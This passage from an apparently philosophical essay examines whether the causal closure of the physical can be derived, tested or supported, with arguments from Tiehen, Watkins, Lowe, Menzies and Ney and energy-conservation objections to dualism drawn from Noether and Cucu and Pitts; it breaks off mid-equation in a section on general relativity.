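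Finally, he imagines a world *w*\* that contains both ectoplasm and a second non-physical substance, "prevectoplasm". The ectoplasm is about to stop the 8-ball, but the prevectoplasm stops the ectoplasm, as Fighter stopped Enemy. The ball drops into the pocket exactly as it does in our world. Nothing slows it down, so no energy disappears. Tiehen adds that, by a law of *w*\*, prevectoplasm always stops ectoplasm from interfering. This law guarantees that energy is conserved in *w*\*, so he counts the conservation of energy as a law there too.

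Our world and *w*\* thus match in every physical fact and every physical law. But in *w*\* the 8-ball would not have reached the pocket without the prevectoplasm, so a non-physical thing is one of the causes of a physical event. Tiehen concludes that closure is false in *w*\*, and that the physical truths therefore do not entail closure. The balls could instead be particles in a brain, and the two substances could be conflicting desires in a non-physical mind. Sophie Gibb has explored a dualist account of the mind along these lines.

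A critic might say that if conservation is a law in *w*\*, the ball would have reached the pocket even without the prevectoplasm, since laws hold whatever happens. Tiehen replies that conservation is a law in *w*\* partly because prevectoplasm always intervenes, so we can't assume that the law would still hold if it didn't. He also grants that P and T together entail closure, since T rules out both substances. But this shows only that physicalism entails closure, and dualists already accept that entailment.

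The example works better against strong closure, the claim that physical events have *only* physical causes, than against the weaker claim that each has a *sufficient* physical cause. Given the laws of *w*\*, including the one about prevectoplasm, a cue ball that strikes in that way always sends the 8-ball into the pocket, so in that sense the strike is sufficient. Tiehen could answer that a cause is not complete if the effect also depends on something else. But he can't avoid the problem by dropping the law about prevectoplasm, because conservation would then hold only by accident in *w*\*, and *w*\* would no longer have the same physical laws as our world.

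The philosopher Phil Dowe would reject the example for another reason. On his theory, one thing causes another by exchanging a conserved quantity with it, such as energy or momentum. An absence, such as the absence of interference, has nothing to exchange. Dowe therefore calls double prevention "quasi-causation", and on his view the prevectoplasm does not cause the ball to drop.

Tiehen answers by adopting the rival view that causes are whatever makes a difference to their effects. He points out that many philosophers think this view is needed to make sense of mental causation. He also cites an argument by Andrew Russo (2016) that the bodily mechanisms behind human action involve double prevention. If double prevention isn't causation, mental events don't cause our actions, even if physicalism is true. Since physicalism is compatible with the difference-making view, physicalists should want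 an argument that doesn't require them to reject it.

This answer has force against David Lewis, who defended both a causal argument for physicalism and a difference-making theory of causation, but little against Jaegwon Kim, who openly relied on a view closer to Dowe's. Even if Dowe is right, though, the physical truths alone would not entail closure. We would also need his theory of causation, a philosophical theory that physicists could not establish by adding to their list of facts.

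### All-and-some statements

If closure can't be deduced, perhaps observation can confirm or refute it directly. Its logical form makes this difficult:

For **every** physical event that has a cause, there is **some** physical event that is a sufficient cause of it.

John Watkins (1957), in *Between Analytic and Empirical*, called claims of this form "all-and-some" statements. Watkins was a follower of Karl Popper, who held that scientists can never prove their theories but must be able to say what observation would refute them. Watkins's main example, borrowed from Hempel, is "every substance is soluble in some solvent". He placed such statements at the end of a series of four:

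| Kind of statement | Example | Can observation prove it? | Can observation refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something exists in a place we can search | There is a mermaid in this pond | Yes | Yes |
| All things of one kind have some feature | All ravens are black | No | Yes |
| Something exists somewhere | A mermaid exists | Yes | No |
| Everything is related to something or other | Every substance has a solvent | No | No |

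If a mermaid is in a pond and we search all of it, we are certain to find her. If we can search only a tenth of the region where she could be, our chance is one in ten. As the region grows without limit, that chance approaches zero, so a failed search gives us no evidence about whether a mermaid exists somewhere. Similarly, a chemist who fails to dissolve a metal can't conclude that it has no solvent, because one may be found tomorrow. And however many substances chemists dissolve, the next one may have no solvent.

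Closure resembles the claim about solvents in that no number of searches for physical causes can verify or refute it. A muscle twitch may have a physical cause that physiologists failed to find, and even if they trace a million twitches to physical causes, the next may be an exception. Watkins called influential claims of this kind "haunted-universe doctrines" because someone who believes that a house is haunted can take a rustle as confirmation but need not take a quiet night as evidence against it. His example was determinism, the doctrine that strict laws govern every event. According to an online summary by Banno (2020), Watkins's *Confirmable and Influential Metaphysics* (1958) extended the analysis to the doctrine that every mental event has a corresponding physical event in the organism.

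Physicalism has the same form, because "depends wholly on the physical" means that there are *some* physical facts on which a thing depends. Even a well-attested ghost would not refute physicalism by itself, because we would also need to know that the ghost did not depend on anything physical, and we could not observe that directly.

Some all-and-some statements can be tested. Watkins contrasted "everybody has a soul-mate" with "everybody has a mother". If we specify that a person's mother is someone to whom an umbilical cord once joined them, we know where to look, and a baby that began life in a test tube would be a counterexample. Closure becomes testable in the same way if we say which physical cause to expect and where. Physiologists could refute the claim that every voluntary movement of the arm follows a signal along a motor nerve, for example, but that would not refute closure, because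 the movement might have some other physical cause.

Such statements still have content. "Every substance has a solvent" conflicts with the scientific hypothesis "gold is insoluble", and closure conflicts with any theory on which a soul moves nerve cells that no physical event was sufficient to move. If such a theory survived severe tests, there would be good reason to give up closure.

Hempel (1958), in *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability*, objected that some all-and-some statements can be refuted with the help of other hypotheses. One example is the claim that every person will die before the age of 150 unless there is an elixir of life somewhere. If we also accept that there is no elixir, it follows that everyone will die before 150, which a single person aged 150 would refute.

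Closure can be tested in this way too. If we assume that physicists already know all the physical forces at work in the body, closure implies that known forces are sufficient for every bodily movement. But if an experiment contradicted this prediction, the assumption might be wrong rather than closure. The physicist Pierre Duhem, whom Watkins quotes, made the general point that a failed prediction shows that at least one of the premises behind it is wrong, but not which one.

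Physicists faced this choice in the 1920s, when the electrons from some radioactive atoms seemed to carry away too little energy. Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy is not always conserved. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an undetected particle, now called the neutrino, carried off the rest. Ribeiro (2014), in *Karl Popper's Conception of Metaphysics and Its Problems*, notes that confirmation took twenty-six years. Pauli was right to look for a hidden physical cause, but if nobody had ever found the neutrino, a determined defender of conservation could have kept waiting for the evidence.

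Repeated failure to find something can still be evidence that it doesn't exist. Watkins describes a researcher who looks for a cure for a disease and repeatedly fails. It would be sensible for her to give up, although nobody has proved that there is no cure. A century of failed searches for the physical cause of some bodily movement would likewise make closure less believable without strictly refuting it.

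### Is this different from "all copper conducts"?

Ordinary scientific laws also go beyond the evidence, so this is not a special weakness of physicalism. However many pieces of copper have conducted electricity in tests, it doesn't logically follow that the next one will.

To illustrate how a general claim gains support, Watkins imagines someone who wants to know whether all swans are white and asks the keeper of a swannery. Asking how many white swans the keeper has seen is a poor question, because even hundreds of thousands mean little if there was once a black one. It is better to ask whether the keeper has ever seen a swan that was not white.

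A piece of copper that does not conduct would be a counterexample to the law that copper conducts, and a laboratory could produce one and let others test it. Causal closure is harder to test, because scientists treat the many physical events for which nobody has identified a sufficient physical cause as unsolved problems, not as counterexamples. Physicalism also concerns everything there is, including things no one has yet thought of, whereas the law about copper concerns one metal.

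Dualists face the same problem. Their claim that something mental does not depend on anything physical denies an all-and-some statement. Watkins notes that observation can neither verify nor refute such a denial, because verifying it would refute the original statement and refuting it would verify the original.

Popper came to think that people could argue rationally about doctrines of this kind. In his intellectual autobiography, *Unended Quest*, he recalls that he once regarded his belief in a real external world as only a confession of faith. He later decided that a metaphysical theory is an attempt to solve a problem, and that we can compare it with its rivals by how well it solves that problem. He used the term "metaphysical research programme" for untestable ideas that guide scientists towards testable theories and shape what they accept as a good explanation.

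Popper's most controversial example of an untestable theory was natural selection. If we found only three species of bacteria on Mars, he argued, Darwinists would say that only those three were well enough adapted to survive. He still thought the theory invaluable because it helps biologists study, for example, how bacteria adapt to penicillin. He later withdrew his claim that natural selection is untestable, a reminder that a theory may look untestable only because nobody has yet worked out how to test it.

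Popper's list of research programmes also includes the atomism of Democritus, the ancestor of modern physicalism. He thought atomism began as metaphysics and became science once people could test it. Ribeiro objects that claims about the nature of everything are too general to become testable, although scientists can develop testable theories under their guidance. The history of atomism supports her. Chemists and physicists established that ordinary matter is made of atoms, but they never established that nothing exists except atoms and the void. Physicists gave up that second claim when they accepted fields, which are neither atoms nor void.

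## How does the causal argument for physicalism work, and does it assume its conclusion?

Physical facts alone do not entail causal closure, and no observation can strictly verify it, but philosophers can still take it as a premise. The best-known argument that does so is the causal argument for physicalism. David Lewis gave an early version in 1966, and Papineau and Kim developed it. Justin Tiehen (2015), in *Explaining Causal Closure*, calls it the most influential argument for physicalism today, but he thinks physicalists should stop using it, although he is one himself.

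Papineau's version has three premises:

1. Closure: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Interaction: mental events have physical effects.
3. No overdetermination: these effects do not regularly have two separate causes, each sufficient by itself.

The conclusion is that mental events are physical events.

By the interaction premise, the woman's decision to raise her arm caused the movement. By the closure premise, something physical, presumably a pattern of activity in her brain, was also enough to cause it. If the decision and the brain activity were separate, every deliberate movement would have two sufficient causes, which the overdetermination premise rules out. The decision must therefore be the brain activity.

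Ney follows Kim in taking an event to be an object's having a property at a time, such as this woman's deciding at noon. On this view, the decision can be the brain activity only if deciding is the same property as having that activity in one's brain. The argument therefore leads to reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties are physical properties. Non-reductive physicalists hold that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them. Ney notes that they can adapt the argument by not counting an event and the physical event it depends on as rival causes.

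Ney also states the argument in a form that covers any event someone might think non-physical, whether mental, biological or of some other kind. This version counts against vital forces as well as souls.

### Finding a wording for closure

Physicalists need a closure premise that is strong enough to yield the conclusion and weak enough for evidence to support. Lowe (2000), in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, doubts they can find one. He also thinks a closure premise is too strong if it makes the overdetermination premise unnecessary. Interactionist dualists already accept that minds move bodies, so Lowe thinks a physicalist who simply adds that nothing non-physical moves bodies is asserting what the dualist denies.

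Of the versions in the table below, Montero distinguishes the weak, strong and two-way ones, and Lowe discusses those about moments and immediate causes. The version about physical properties comes from Garcia, as reported in Buhler's *No Good Arguments for Causal Closure* (2020).

| Version | Wording | Could a non-physical decision still help to raise the arm? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause | Yes, as a link in the causal chain or as a second cause |
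| Every moment | Whenever a physical event has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause at that same moment | Yes, as a second cause, or as a link at the same moment as its physical cause |
| Physical properties | Every physical effect has a direct cause that produces it wholly through physical properties | Yes, as a second cause |
| Immediate causes | If we trace a physical event back through its immediate causes, we find only physical events | Perhaps, by making it the case that one physical event causes another |
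| Strong | Physical effects have only physical causes | No |
| Two-way | The physical and the non-physical do not interact causally | No, and a broken bone could not cause a non-physical pain either |

The weak version fails because a sufficient physical cause can produce its effect through a non-physical one. Suppose that activity in the woman's brain 100 milliseconds before the movement causes a non-physical decision 10 milliseconds later, and that the decision causes the movement. The brain activity is a sufficient physical cause, because it guarantees the decision and the decision guarantees the movement. The movement isn't overdetermined, because both causes belong to a single chain, just as the first and fifth dominoes in a row both cause the last one to fall. All three premises are therefore true in this example, even though the decision isn't physical.

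Lowe thinks such a decision could explain why seemingly separate physical causes converge on one movement. He describes a man who walks to a well and dies when the wind blows a slate onto his head. The death is a coincidence because separate chains of events brought the man and the slate together. It would not have been a coincidence if a jealous neighbour had set a trip-wire that dislodged the slate when the man arrived. When physiologists trace an arm movement backwards, they find many seemingly separate chains of nerve signals that converge on it. Lowe suggests that a non-physical decision may connect these chains, as the trip-wire connects the man's arrival with the fall of the slate.

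In this model, the physical events at the moment of the decision are not enough to cause the movement. Physiologists could in principle detect this, so Lowe's proposal is testable. Montero excludes such cases by requiring a sufficient physical cause to be "physical through and through", with no non-physical links. But this makes closure a stronger claim, and evidence that only traces movements back to earlier brain activity does not establish it.

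The version about moments, which is close to Kim's own wording, requires a sufficient physical cause at 90 milliseconds as well as at 100. Lowe finds this extravagant, because between any two moments there is another, and nobody has checked them all. His complaint seems too strict, since we don't doubt that a filmed ball had a position between two frames. But a dualist can still question the further claim that the physical process remains *sufficient* between observations.

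Lowe also points out that a brain event might cause a decision at the same moment and move the arm partly through it. Christopher Peacocke argued in 1979 that the movement would still be overdetermined. In his example, you press a button that lights a bonfire electrically, and I take your gesture as a signal to put a match to it. My action depends on yours, but the fire still has two sufficient causes. Lowe replies that your button would have lit the fire without my match, whereas in his case the brain event would not have moved the arm without the decision. Lowe is right, so physicalists must also argue that causes cannot be simultaneous with their effects.

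Even the version about immediate causes may leave room for a mind. Lowe imagines a world with no first event, in which every physical event has an earlier physical cause. Someone might still say that this world exists, rather than another, because God chose it. God would then have caused the *fact* that certain physical events cause others, without being part of any causal chain. Lowe suggests that a human decision might similarly make it the case that some brain events cause a movement. The example may show that this idea is intelligible, but it gives us little reason to think decisions work this way, because Lowe declines to describe how they would.

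Garcia's wording deals with a different problem. A brain event might be physical and sufficient for a grimace, yet produce the grimace partly through a non-physical property, such as a painful feel. Garcia therefore requires the cause to work entirely through its physical properties. He also considers a stricter version, in which those properties must be at the same level as the effect. An effect on atoms, for example, would need a cause that works through atomic properties.

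Buhler concludes that closure resembles physicalism more closely as philosophers state it more precisely, while vaguer versions accommodate non-physical causes more easily. This trade-off is real, but he overstates it. Even strong closure is not equivalent to physicalism, because epiphenomenalists can accept it. Strong closure rules out non-physical minds only when combined with the interaction premise.

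### Are sufficient causes really causes?

Menzies (2015), in *The Causal Closure Argument is No Threat to Non-Reductive Physicalism*, argues that the problem is the phrase "sufficient cause". He borrows examples from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. A man takes contraceptive pills and does not become pregnant. Given the laws of nature, taking the pills is sufficient for his not becoming pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Similarly, casting a "dissolving spell" on an aspirin and dropping it in water is sufficient for it to dissolve, but the spell is irrelevant.

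Menzies concludes that a cause must make a difference. In a simplified form of Lewis's theory, *C* causes *E* only if

(a) if *C* occurred, *E* would occur; and  
(b) if *C* did not occur, *E* would not occur.

The spell meets condition (a) but not (b), and the same is true of flipping a light switch *quickly*. If you had not flipped it quickly, you might have flipped it slowly, and the light would still have come on, because flipping the switch made the difference, whatever the speed.

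Now let *M* be the woman's decision and *N* the exact pattern of nerve firings that underlies it. *N* is sufficient for her arm to rise, so closure is true. But if *N* had not occurred, a slightly different pattern might have underlain the same decision, and her arm would still have risen. *N* fails condition (b), while *M* meets both conditions. The movement has one difference-making cause, the decision, so it isn't overdetermined. Menzies holds that all three premises are true and that the decision is still not identical to the nerve firings.

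Physicalists could instead assume that every physical effect has a physical cause that makes a difference. Menzies accepts that the argument is then valid, but he thinks the new premise is false. He cites evidence from macaque monkeys that the brain encodes an intention in the combined firing rate of many neurons, so small changes in individual firings don't matter.

That evidence seems to help his opponents. If the combined firing rate makes the difference to the movement, then something physical does, because the combined rate is as physical as the individual firings. Menzies considers a related objection, that the set of all possible patterns underlying a decision makes a difference, and answers that such a mixed collection need not count as a physical property. But physiologists can measure a combined firing rate, so his answer does not obviously apply to it.

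Menzies's objection to the usual wording is stronger. It doesn't directly support dualism, since he thinks mental properties depend on physical ones. But a dualist who believes that laws of nature tie each decision to a range of brain patterns could apparently make the same reply, so physicalists who use the argument need to say what they mean by "cause".

### Epiphenomenalism and the firing squad

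Epiphenomenalists reject the interaction premise. According to Menzies, Papineau answers that the mind's power to affect the body is a central part of common sense. Papineau adds that epiphenomenalism is needlessly complicated because it requires "danglers", things with causes but no effects.

Neither answer is a proof or comes from physics. Kim, who came close to epiphenomenalism himself, drew a more cautious conclusion. As Ney points out, his version of the argument shows only that supposedly non-physical events either are physical or have no physical effects. Anyone who isn't troubled by epiphenomenalism needs another reason to be a physicalist.

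The usual example of overdetermination is a firing squad in which two bullets reach a prisoner's heart together and either would have killed him. Critics ask why minds and brains could not cause actions in the same way. Buhler mentions the reply that the bullets' impacts are parts of one fatal event, just as we do not count the impact of each limb separately when someone falls from a great height. But physicalists can accept that firing squads overdetermine deaths, and need only deny that every deliberate action is overdetermined.

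Tiehen gives a better reason for denying it, which is that we could never have evidence for it. Two bullets can leave two entrance wounds, so there is separate evidence for each, but a soul and a brain that both caused the same movement would leave no separate traces. Once we had fully explained the movement in terms of the brain, adding the soul would explain nothing more.

Non-reductive physicalists often answer that the mental cause depends on the physical one, so they aren't like two marksmen. They also differ from a discarded match and a breeze that together start a bush fire, since, as Menzies notes, the fire would not have happened without both. By contrast, a decision could still have raised the arm if the brain pattern underlying it had been slightly different.

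Ney thinks the overdetermination premise doesn't need separate support, because it follows from closure. Suppose Billy and Suzy each throw a rock hard enough to break a window, and the rocks strike it together. An explanation that mentions only Billy's throw is incomplete. Likewise, if a soul overdetermined even one arm movement, a complete explanation of the movement would have to mention the soul. Ney therefore takes closure to require that every physical event with a cause have a *complete* physical explanation, which rules out a second, non-physical cause.

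Ney's closure premise requires more than a sufficient physical cause. Billy's throw was sufficient to break the window, but it was not the whole explanation. Ney's premise therefore fails Lowe's test, because it makes the overdetermination premise unnecessary. Ney admits that the step from closure to no overdetermination needs more work.

But Lowe's test seems too strict. In any valid argument, anyone who denies the conclusion must also deny a premise. An argument begs the question if people have no reason to accept a premise unless they already accept the conclusion. Bishop makes this kind of objection in *The Hidden Premise in the Causal Argument for Physicalism*. According to Menzies, Bishop thinks the argument relies on an unstated premise that only physical causes have effects. To answer such objections, physicalists need independent reasons for closure.

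### Tiehen's baseball argument

Tiehen thinks that reductive physicalists cannot have such reasons. His example is the Kansas City Royals, an American baseball team that did not win the World Series, the sport's championship, in 2003. Since there was no championship-winning Royals team that year, it could not have caused anything. We can turn this into a closure principle and copy the causal argument:

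1. Every event that has a cause has a cause other than the 2003 champion Royals.
2. The 2003 champions had effects.
3. The 2003 champions were not merely redundant causes of those effects.

Therefore the 2003 champions were not the Royals.

The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but nobody would find out who won this way. To know that the closure premise is true, we first have to know that the Royals did not win, perhaps from watching a recording, and by then we no longer need the argument.

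Tiehen believes that physicalists are in the same position, because their evidence supports closure only by first supporting physicalism. He grants that the causal argument may be sound but denies that it is *cogent*, that is, able to give us our reason for believing its conclusion. Ney takes his view to be that the argument is at best circular, but Tiehen says he is not accusing physicalists of begging the question, since a recording of the World Series could persuade someone who started out doubting the result.

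Melnyk argued in 2003 that closure has independent support. Scientists find sufficient physical causes for many effects without assuming physicalism, he claims, and we can then generalise to all physical effects. Tiehen accepts the individual findings, but he thinks that a reductive physicalist cannot generalise from them in this way. His argument has four steps:

1. If every event is physical, that alone explains why closure is true, just as the absence of unicorns explains why nothing has a unicorn as its only cause.
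2. Someone who adds that closure is also an independent law of nature gives two separate, sufficient explanations of the same truth. This is a kind of overdetermination, and people who reject it in the case of minds and brains should reject it here too.
3. Reductive physicalists must therefore admit that if there *had* been non-physical events, closure would have been false. If there had been unicorns, after all, they would have left hoofprints.
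4. Nobody who admits this can use induction to support closure while leaving open whether non-physical events exist.

Tiehen supports the last step with an example about copper. If you think your copper samples would not have conducted electricity had they been slightly warmer, you cannot conclude from them that all copper conducts, because some copper is warmer than your samples.

### Ney's reply

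Ney mainly disputes the claim that having two explanations of closure would be objectionable overdetermination. The fact that someone is a philosopher is explained both by Justin's being a philosopher and by Alyssa's, and nobody objects. Philosophers usually reject overdetermination by separate *causes*, often because they think causes transfer energy or some other conserved quantity to their effects, but nobody thinks facts explain other facts that way. The two explanations may also answer different questions. The fact that every event is physical may explain what closure's being true consists in, while the laws of nature explain why events follow that pattern.

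Ney also questions whether the claim that every event is physical explains closure. The claim entails closure, but entailment is not always explanation, and a claim that doesn't mention causes may not explain a fact about causes. Physicalists could then say that only the laws of nature explain closure and still believe that every event is physical.

Ney's example of the philosophers shows that a fact can have two explanations without any problem, but it does not answer Tiehen's worry, which is about evidence. If we already know that every event is physical, finding only physical causes gives us no reason to believe in an extra law of closure, because we would find the same thing without the law.

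Tiehen's argument is weaker against someone who has not yet decided whether every event is physical. Suppose experiments on magnets and falling weights established laws that would rule out non-physical influences even if non-physical things existed. This person could learn closure from those laws and then conclude that minds are physical. She would still have the evidence for the laws after becoming a physicalist. The causal argument is therefore not circular if physics provides such evidence. Ney thinks physics does make closure true, but leaves open exactly how scientific results support it.

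Tiehen still draws on the evidence from physiology. He argues that if minds were non-physical and moved bodies, we should expect to find movements that physical causes could not explain. We know of no clear case, and the best explanation is that every event is physical. Closure then follows from physicalism, but it is not a premise in the argument for it.

The order matters when dualists offer other arguments for their view. Papineau thinks that even a compelling argument for non-physical experiences would force us to accept epiphenomenalism, because closure would remain true. Tiehen thinks such an argument would remove our reason for believing closure, so dualists could again say that the mind moves the body.

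### A causal argument against the identity theory

In *Grounding Causal Closure*, Tiehen addresses the metaphysical question of what it means to say that dualism has a *causal* problem. He compares dualism with the identity theory, which holds that each mental property is a physical property. Pain, for example, might be the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres. Even critics of the identity theory usually agree that it can easily explain how pain makes people cry.

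Many of these critics think that the theory is false because different creatures could feel pain through different physical states. Humans might feel it when their C-fibres fire, and Martians when tubes in their bodies inflate. If so, no mental property is identical to a physical property, so every physical event that has a cause has a cause that does not involve a mental property identical to a physical one.

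If this principle replaces the usual closure premise, the causal argument becomes an argument against the identity theory. Yet the identity theory still seems to have no causal problem. If it is false, that is because the properties it describes do not exist, and things that don't exist cause nothing. Tiehen notes that he can construct a similar principle from the fact that he does not own a harmonica.

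Tiehen concludes that closure gives dualism a causal problem only if it is true because of something about causation itself, and not merely because there are no non-physical events. Kim suggested, for instance, that causes must stand in spatial relations to their effects, which a mind without a location could not do. Others hold that causes must transfer energy or momentum. Tiehen thinks these theories of causation are far less plausible than physicalism, and that physicalists need not accept any of them.

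The parallel is imperfect because a non-physical soul pushing a neuron might require physicists to change their account of what makes matter move, whereas Tiehen buying a harmonica would not. If they would have to change it, closure rests on more than the absence of souls. Whether they would have to depends on what the laws of physics rule out.

### What the argument leaves out

Even if all its premises are true, the argument doesn't show that everything is physical. Mental events with no physical effects could be non-physical, and perhaps abstract objects such as numbers could be too. Montero also points out that her weak version of closure covers only physical events that have sufficient causes, so non-physical minds could still influence events that have only partial causes. She thinks this matters little in practice, because it would be odd if only some mental events were physical.

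In *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, Tiehen argues that the causal argument cannot cover causation itself. When someone strikes a match and it lights, there is the striking, the lighting, and the causal relation between them. Physicalists think that this relation is physical or depends wholly on the physical. To show this with the causal argument, they would have to replace "mental events" with "causal relations" in the interaction premise, which would then state that causal relations have physical effects. But the relation is simply the striking's causing the lighting, and it does not help the striking to light the match in the way one person might help another to carry a couch.

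Physicalists also cannot raise epiphenomenalism as an objection here. A non-physical pain might have no effects, but causal relations cannot exist without something causing something.

This omission matters because not everyone agrees that causation is physical. Many philosophers of physics think that the most basic laws of physics do not refer to causes. According to the philosopher Hartry Field, Nancy Cartwright in effect believes in a "causal fluid" that the equations of physics leave out. Field dismisses that view, but Tiehen wants an argument against it. If causation were non-physical, then every case of one physical event causing another would count against physicalism.

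Physicalists might argue instead that it is simpler to suppose that causation is physical. Tiehen replies that if simplicity is a good enough reason to think causation is physical, it is probably a good enough reason to think minds are too, which would make the causal argument unnecessary. He allows that physicalists may have an answer. They could, for example, explain causation as a pattern of difference-making that the physical facts and laws determine. But there is still no widely accepted account of how the physical world gives rise to causation, and the causal argument cannot provide one.

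## Do the laws of physics rule out non-physical causes?

Physicalists who use the causal argument need a reason to accept closure that does not presuppose physicalism, and many cite the conservation of energy. Leibniz argued this way against Descartes in the 1690s, appealing to the conservation of momentum as well. As Leibniz read him, Descartes thought that the total quantity of motion in the world stays the same but that a soul can still change a particle's direction. Leibniz answered that total momentum, which includes direction, is also constant, so a soul cannot change a particle's direction either.

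*Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* quotes the best-known modern version of the argument, from Daniel Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* (1991). Dennett argues that a non-physical mind has no mass or energy, yet to affect a brain cell it would have to accelerate something. That takes energy, and he asks where it would come from. His claim that acceleration takes energy is slightly too broad, because a magnetic field bends an electron's path without changing its energy. But it does change the electron's momentum, so Leibniz's version covers this case.

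Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, set out the objection as two premises:

1. If non-physical minds influenced brains, energy would not be conserved in brains.
2. As a matter of physical law, energy is conserved in brains.

It follows that non-physical minds do not influence brains. The premises are about brains rather than the universe because cosmologists doubt that the universe has a well-defined total energy. A brain's energy isn't constant, since the brain takes in fuel from the blood and gives off heat, but conservation here only requires that any change in the energy inside a region equal the net energy that crosses its boundary.

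### Where the conservation of energy comes from

Physicists derive the conservation of energy from a further assumption, and a single particle is enough to show what it is. Let a particle of mass *m* move along a line, with position *x*, velocity *v* and acceleration *a*. It has energy of motion, ½*mv*², and potential energy *V*, which depends on where the particle is and may also depend on the time *t*. Its total energy is

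*E* = ½*mv*² + *V*(*x*, *t*).

This total can change because the particle speeds up or slows down, because it moves to a place where *V* is different, or because *V* itself changes. Adding these contributions gives

d*E*/d*t* = *mva* + *v* ∂*V*/∂*x* + ∂*V*/∂*t* = *v*(*ma* + ∂*V*/∂*x*) + ∂*V*/∂*t*.

Here ∂*V*/∂*x* is the slope of the potential at a given moment, and ∂*V*/∂*t* is the rate at which the potential changes at a fixed place. The force on the particle is −∂*V*/∂*x*. By Newton's second law, *ma* equals that force, so the bracket is zero and

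d*E*/d*t* = ∂*V*/∂*t*.

The particle's energy therefore stays constant only if the potential does not change with time.

Hermann von Helmholtz, the physicist who did much to establish the conservation of energy in 1847, used a case of this kind to argue against believers in a life force. If such a force could suspend gravity for a moment, it could raise a weight without using energy and then let it fall. For a one-kilogram weight raised ten metres, the potential energy *V* would jump from zero to about 98 joules when gravity returned, with no source for the added energy.

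Suppose that a soul pushes on a particle in a woman's brain only when she decides to raise her arm. Its influence adds a term to *V* that changes with time, so the particle's energy changes. Anyone who assumes that energy is conserved in her brain therefore assumes that no such term exists. Cucu and Pitts conclude that the second premise of the objection assumes what physicalists are trying to prove.

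In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved a general version for all systems whose equations follow from the principle of least action. If the laws of such a system have a continuous symmetry, some quantity is conserved, and the converse also holds. If the laws are the same at all times, energy is conserved, and if they are the same at all places, momentum is conserved. A soul that acts only on one person's brain, and only during that person's lifetime, would break both symmetries.

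Some dualists have tried to avoid this result. Lowe suggested in 1992 that a mind might slightly alter physical constants, such as the charge on the electron, without creating or destroying energy. Cucu and Pitts tested the idea on a simple field, which has a value φ at every point. They let a "constant" *k* in its equation vary, and found that energy appears or disappears at the rate

½φ² ∂*k*/∂*t*,

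which is zero only where *k* really is constant. The philosopher C. J. Ducasse proposed that energy lost in one place might reappear in another. But modern conservation laws hold at each point separately, so the proposal breaks the law twice.

W. D. Hart suggested instead that minds have their own energy, which they exchange with matter at a fixed rate. Cucu and Pitts ask what change in a belief would balance the kinetic energy of a one-gram mass moving at two metres per second. They doubt that anyone could answer without describing the mind with the same kind of equations as physical fields, which would make the mind seem fairly physical.

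They recommend that dualists accept that energy is not conserved where minds act. They note that Leonhard Euler, the leading physicist of the mid-eighteenth century, was the first to formulate local conservation laws and also firmly believed that minds move bodies.

### From proof to evidence

Physicalists can reply that the symmetry is itself well tested. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* counts the conservation of energy among the best-confirmed laws in science, so that rejecting it means going against strong evidence. Physicists have checked it in many kinds of matter, and brains contain the same kinds of atoms as everything else. This reply is an inductive argument, not a proof, and its strength depends on how closely the tests resemble the case in dispute.

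Pitts (2019), in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation*, thinks that experiments on energy conservation in thigh muscles or particle accelerators are irrelevant, because dualists say that souls act on brains, or perhaps on whole bodies. He compares physicalists who rely on such experiments to a drunk who looks for his keys under the street light instead of where he dropped them. The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield says that the gains and losses of energy in a brain might be too small to notice, although he thinks dualists would have to show that this is likely.

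Cucu and Pitts concede that without arguments for interaction, thinking that conservation fails only in brains would be as unreasonable as thinking that it fails only on Venus. They believe such arguments exist, including Richard Swinburne's argument that belief in closure is self-defeating. So the evidence from physics should persuade someone who has no other reason to believe in souls, but it should be much less persuasive to someone who does. Both sides agree that examining brains would be a better test than extrapolating from other matter.

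A small violation of energy conservation would not undermine the rest of physics either. The philosopher Mario Bunge claimed in 1980 that physics, chemistry, biology and economics would collapse if energy were not conserved. Cucu and Pitts reply that engineering would be unaffected as long as souls do not act on machines. Some physicists already study versions of quantum mechanics in which energy is not exactly conserved, for reasons unrelated to minds.

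### Mental forces that conserve energy

Even if energy is exactly conserved in brains, it does not follow that physics is causally closed. Dimitrijević (2015), in *Causal Closure of Physics and the Formulation of Physicalism*, points out that a mental force could be conservative, like gravity. A conservative force comes from a potential that depends only on position, so ∂*V*/∂*t* is zero. Such a mental force might act on particles only when a brain's nerve cells are in a certain arrangement. Energy would stay constant if the force's potential depended on the arrangement but not on time, and momentum would too if the potential depended only on the distances between particles.

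Papineau also accepts that deterministic mental forces are conceivable. He rejects them because physiologists have found no sign of them, which is again evidence against them, but not proof.

Such a force might not give dualists everything they want. The arrangement of the particles would determine when and how strongly it acted, so an earlier physical state would still guarantee the arm's movement. Weak closure would be true even though the mental force was an intermediate cause, and only a stricter version would be false. Dimitrijević expects that physicists who discovered such a force would gradually add it to their list of physical forces. Whether the discovery refuted physicalism would then depend on how we define "physical".

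In 2011 the philosopher Agustín Vicente tried another way to derive closure from conservation. He defined a body as a bearer of conserved quantities, such as energy and charge, and a physical effect as a change in one of them. A cause of a physical effect must then be a force that transfers these quantities between bodies. He dismissed mental forces because it is very hard to imagine physics coming to include them, and because known forces already explain whatever a mental force would. Dimitrijević objects that what we can imagine is poor evidence about future physics. Vicente's second reason is better, but it relies on successful explanations of what happens in bodies, not on the conservation laws.

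### General relativity

Ulrich Mohrhoff and Robin Collins have argued that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, allows for souls that act on matter. Physicists find it hard to say where gravitational energy is located, and many conclude that the theory has no genuine local law of energy conservation. If so, a soul that acted on matter would not violate such a law. Pitts argues that the theory instead makes it harder for souls to act on matter.

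In earlier theories, physicists can add an outside influence that varies in any way they like, and the energy changes accordingly. Einstein's equations are more restrictive. One side describes the curvature of space and time by a quantity G<sub>μν</sub>, whose divergence (roughly, the net amount flowing out of each point) is zero as a matter of mathematics. The other side must therefore have zero divergence too.

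In Pitts's simplest example, which leaves out ordinary matter, the soul's influence is a single number Ψ at each point in space and time. Apart from constant factors, the equations are then

G<sub>μν</sub> = Ψ g<sub>μν</sub>,

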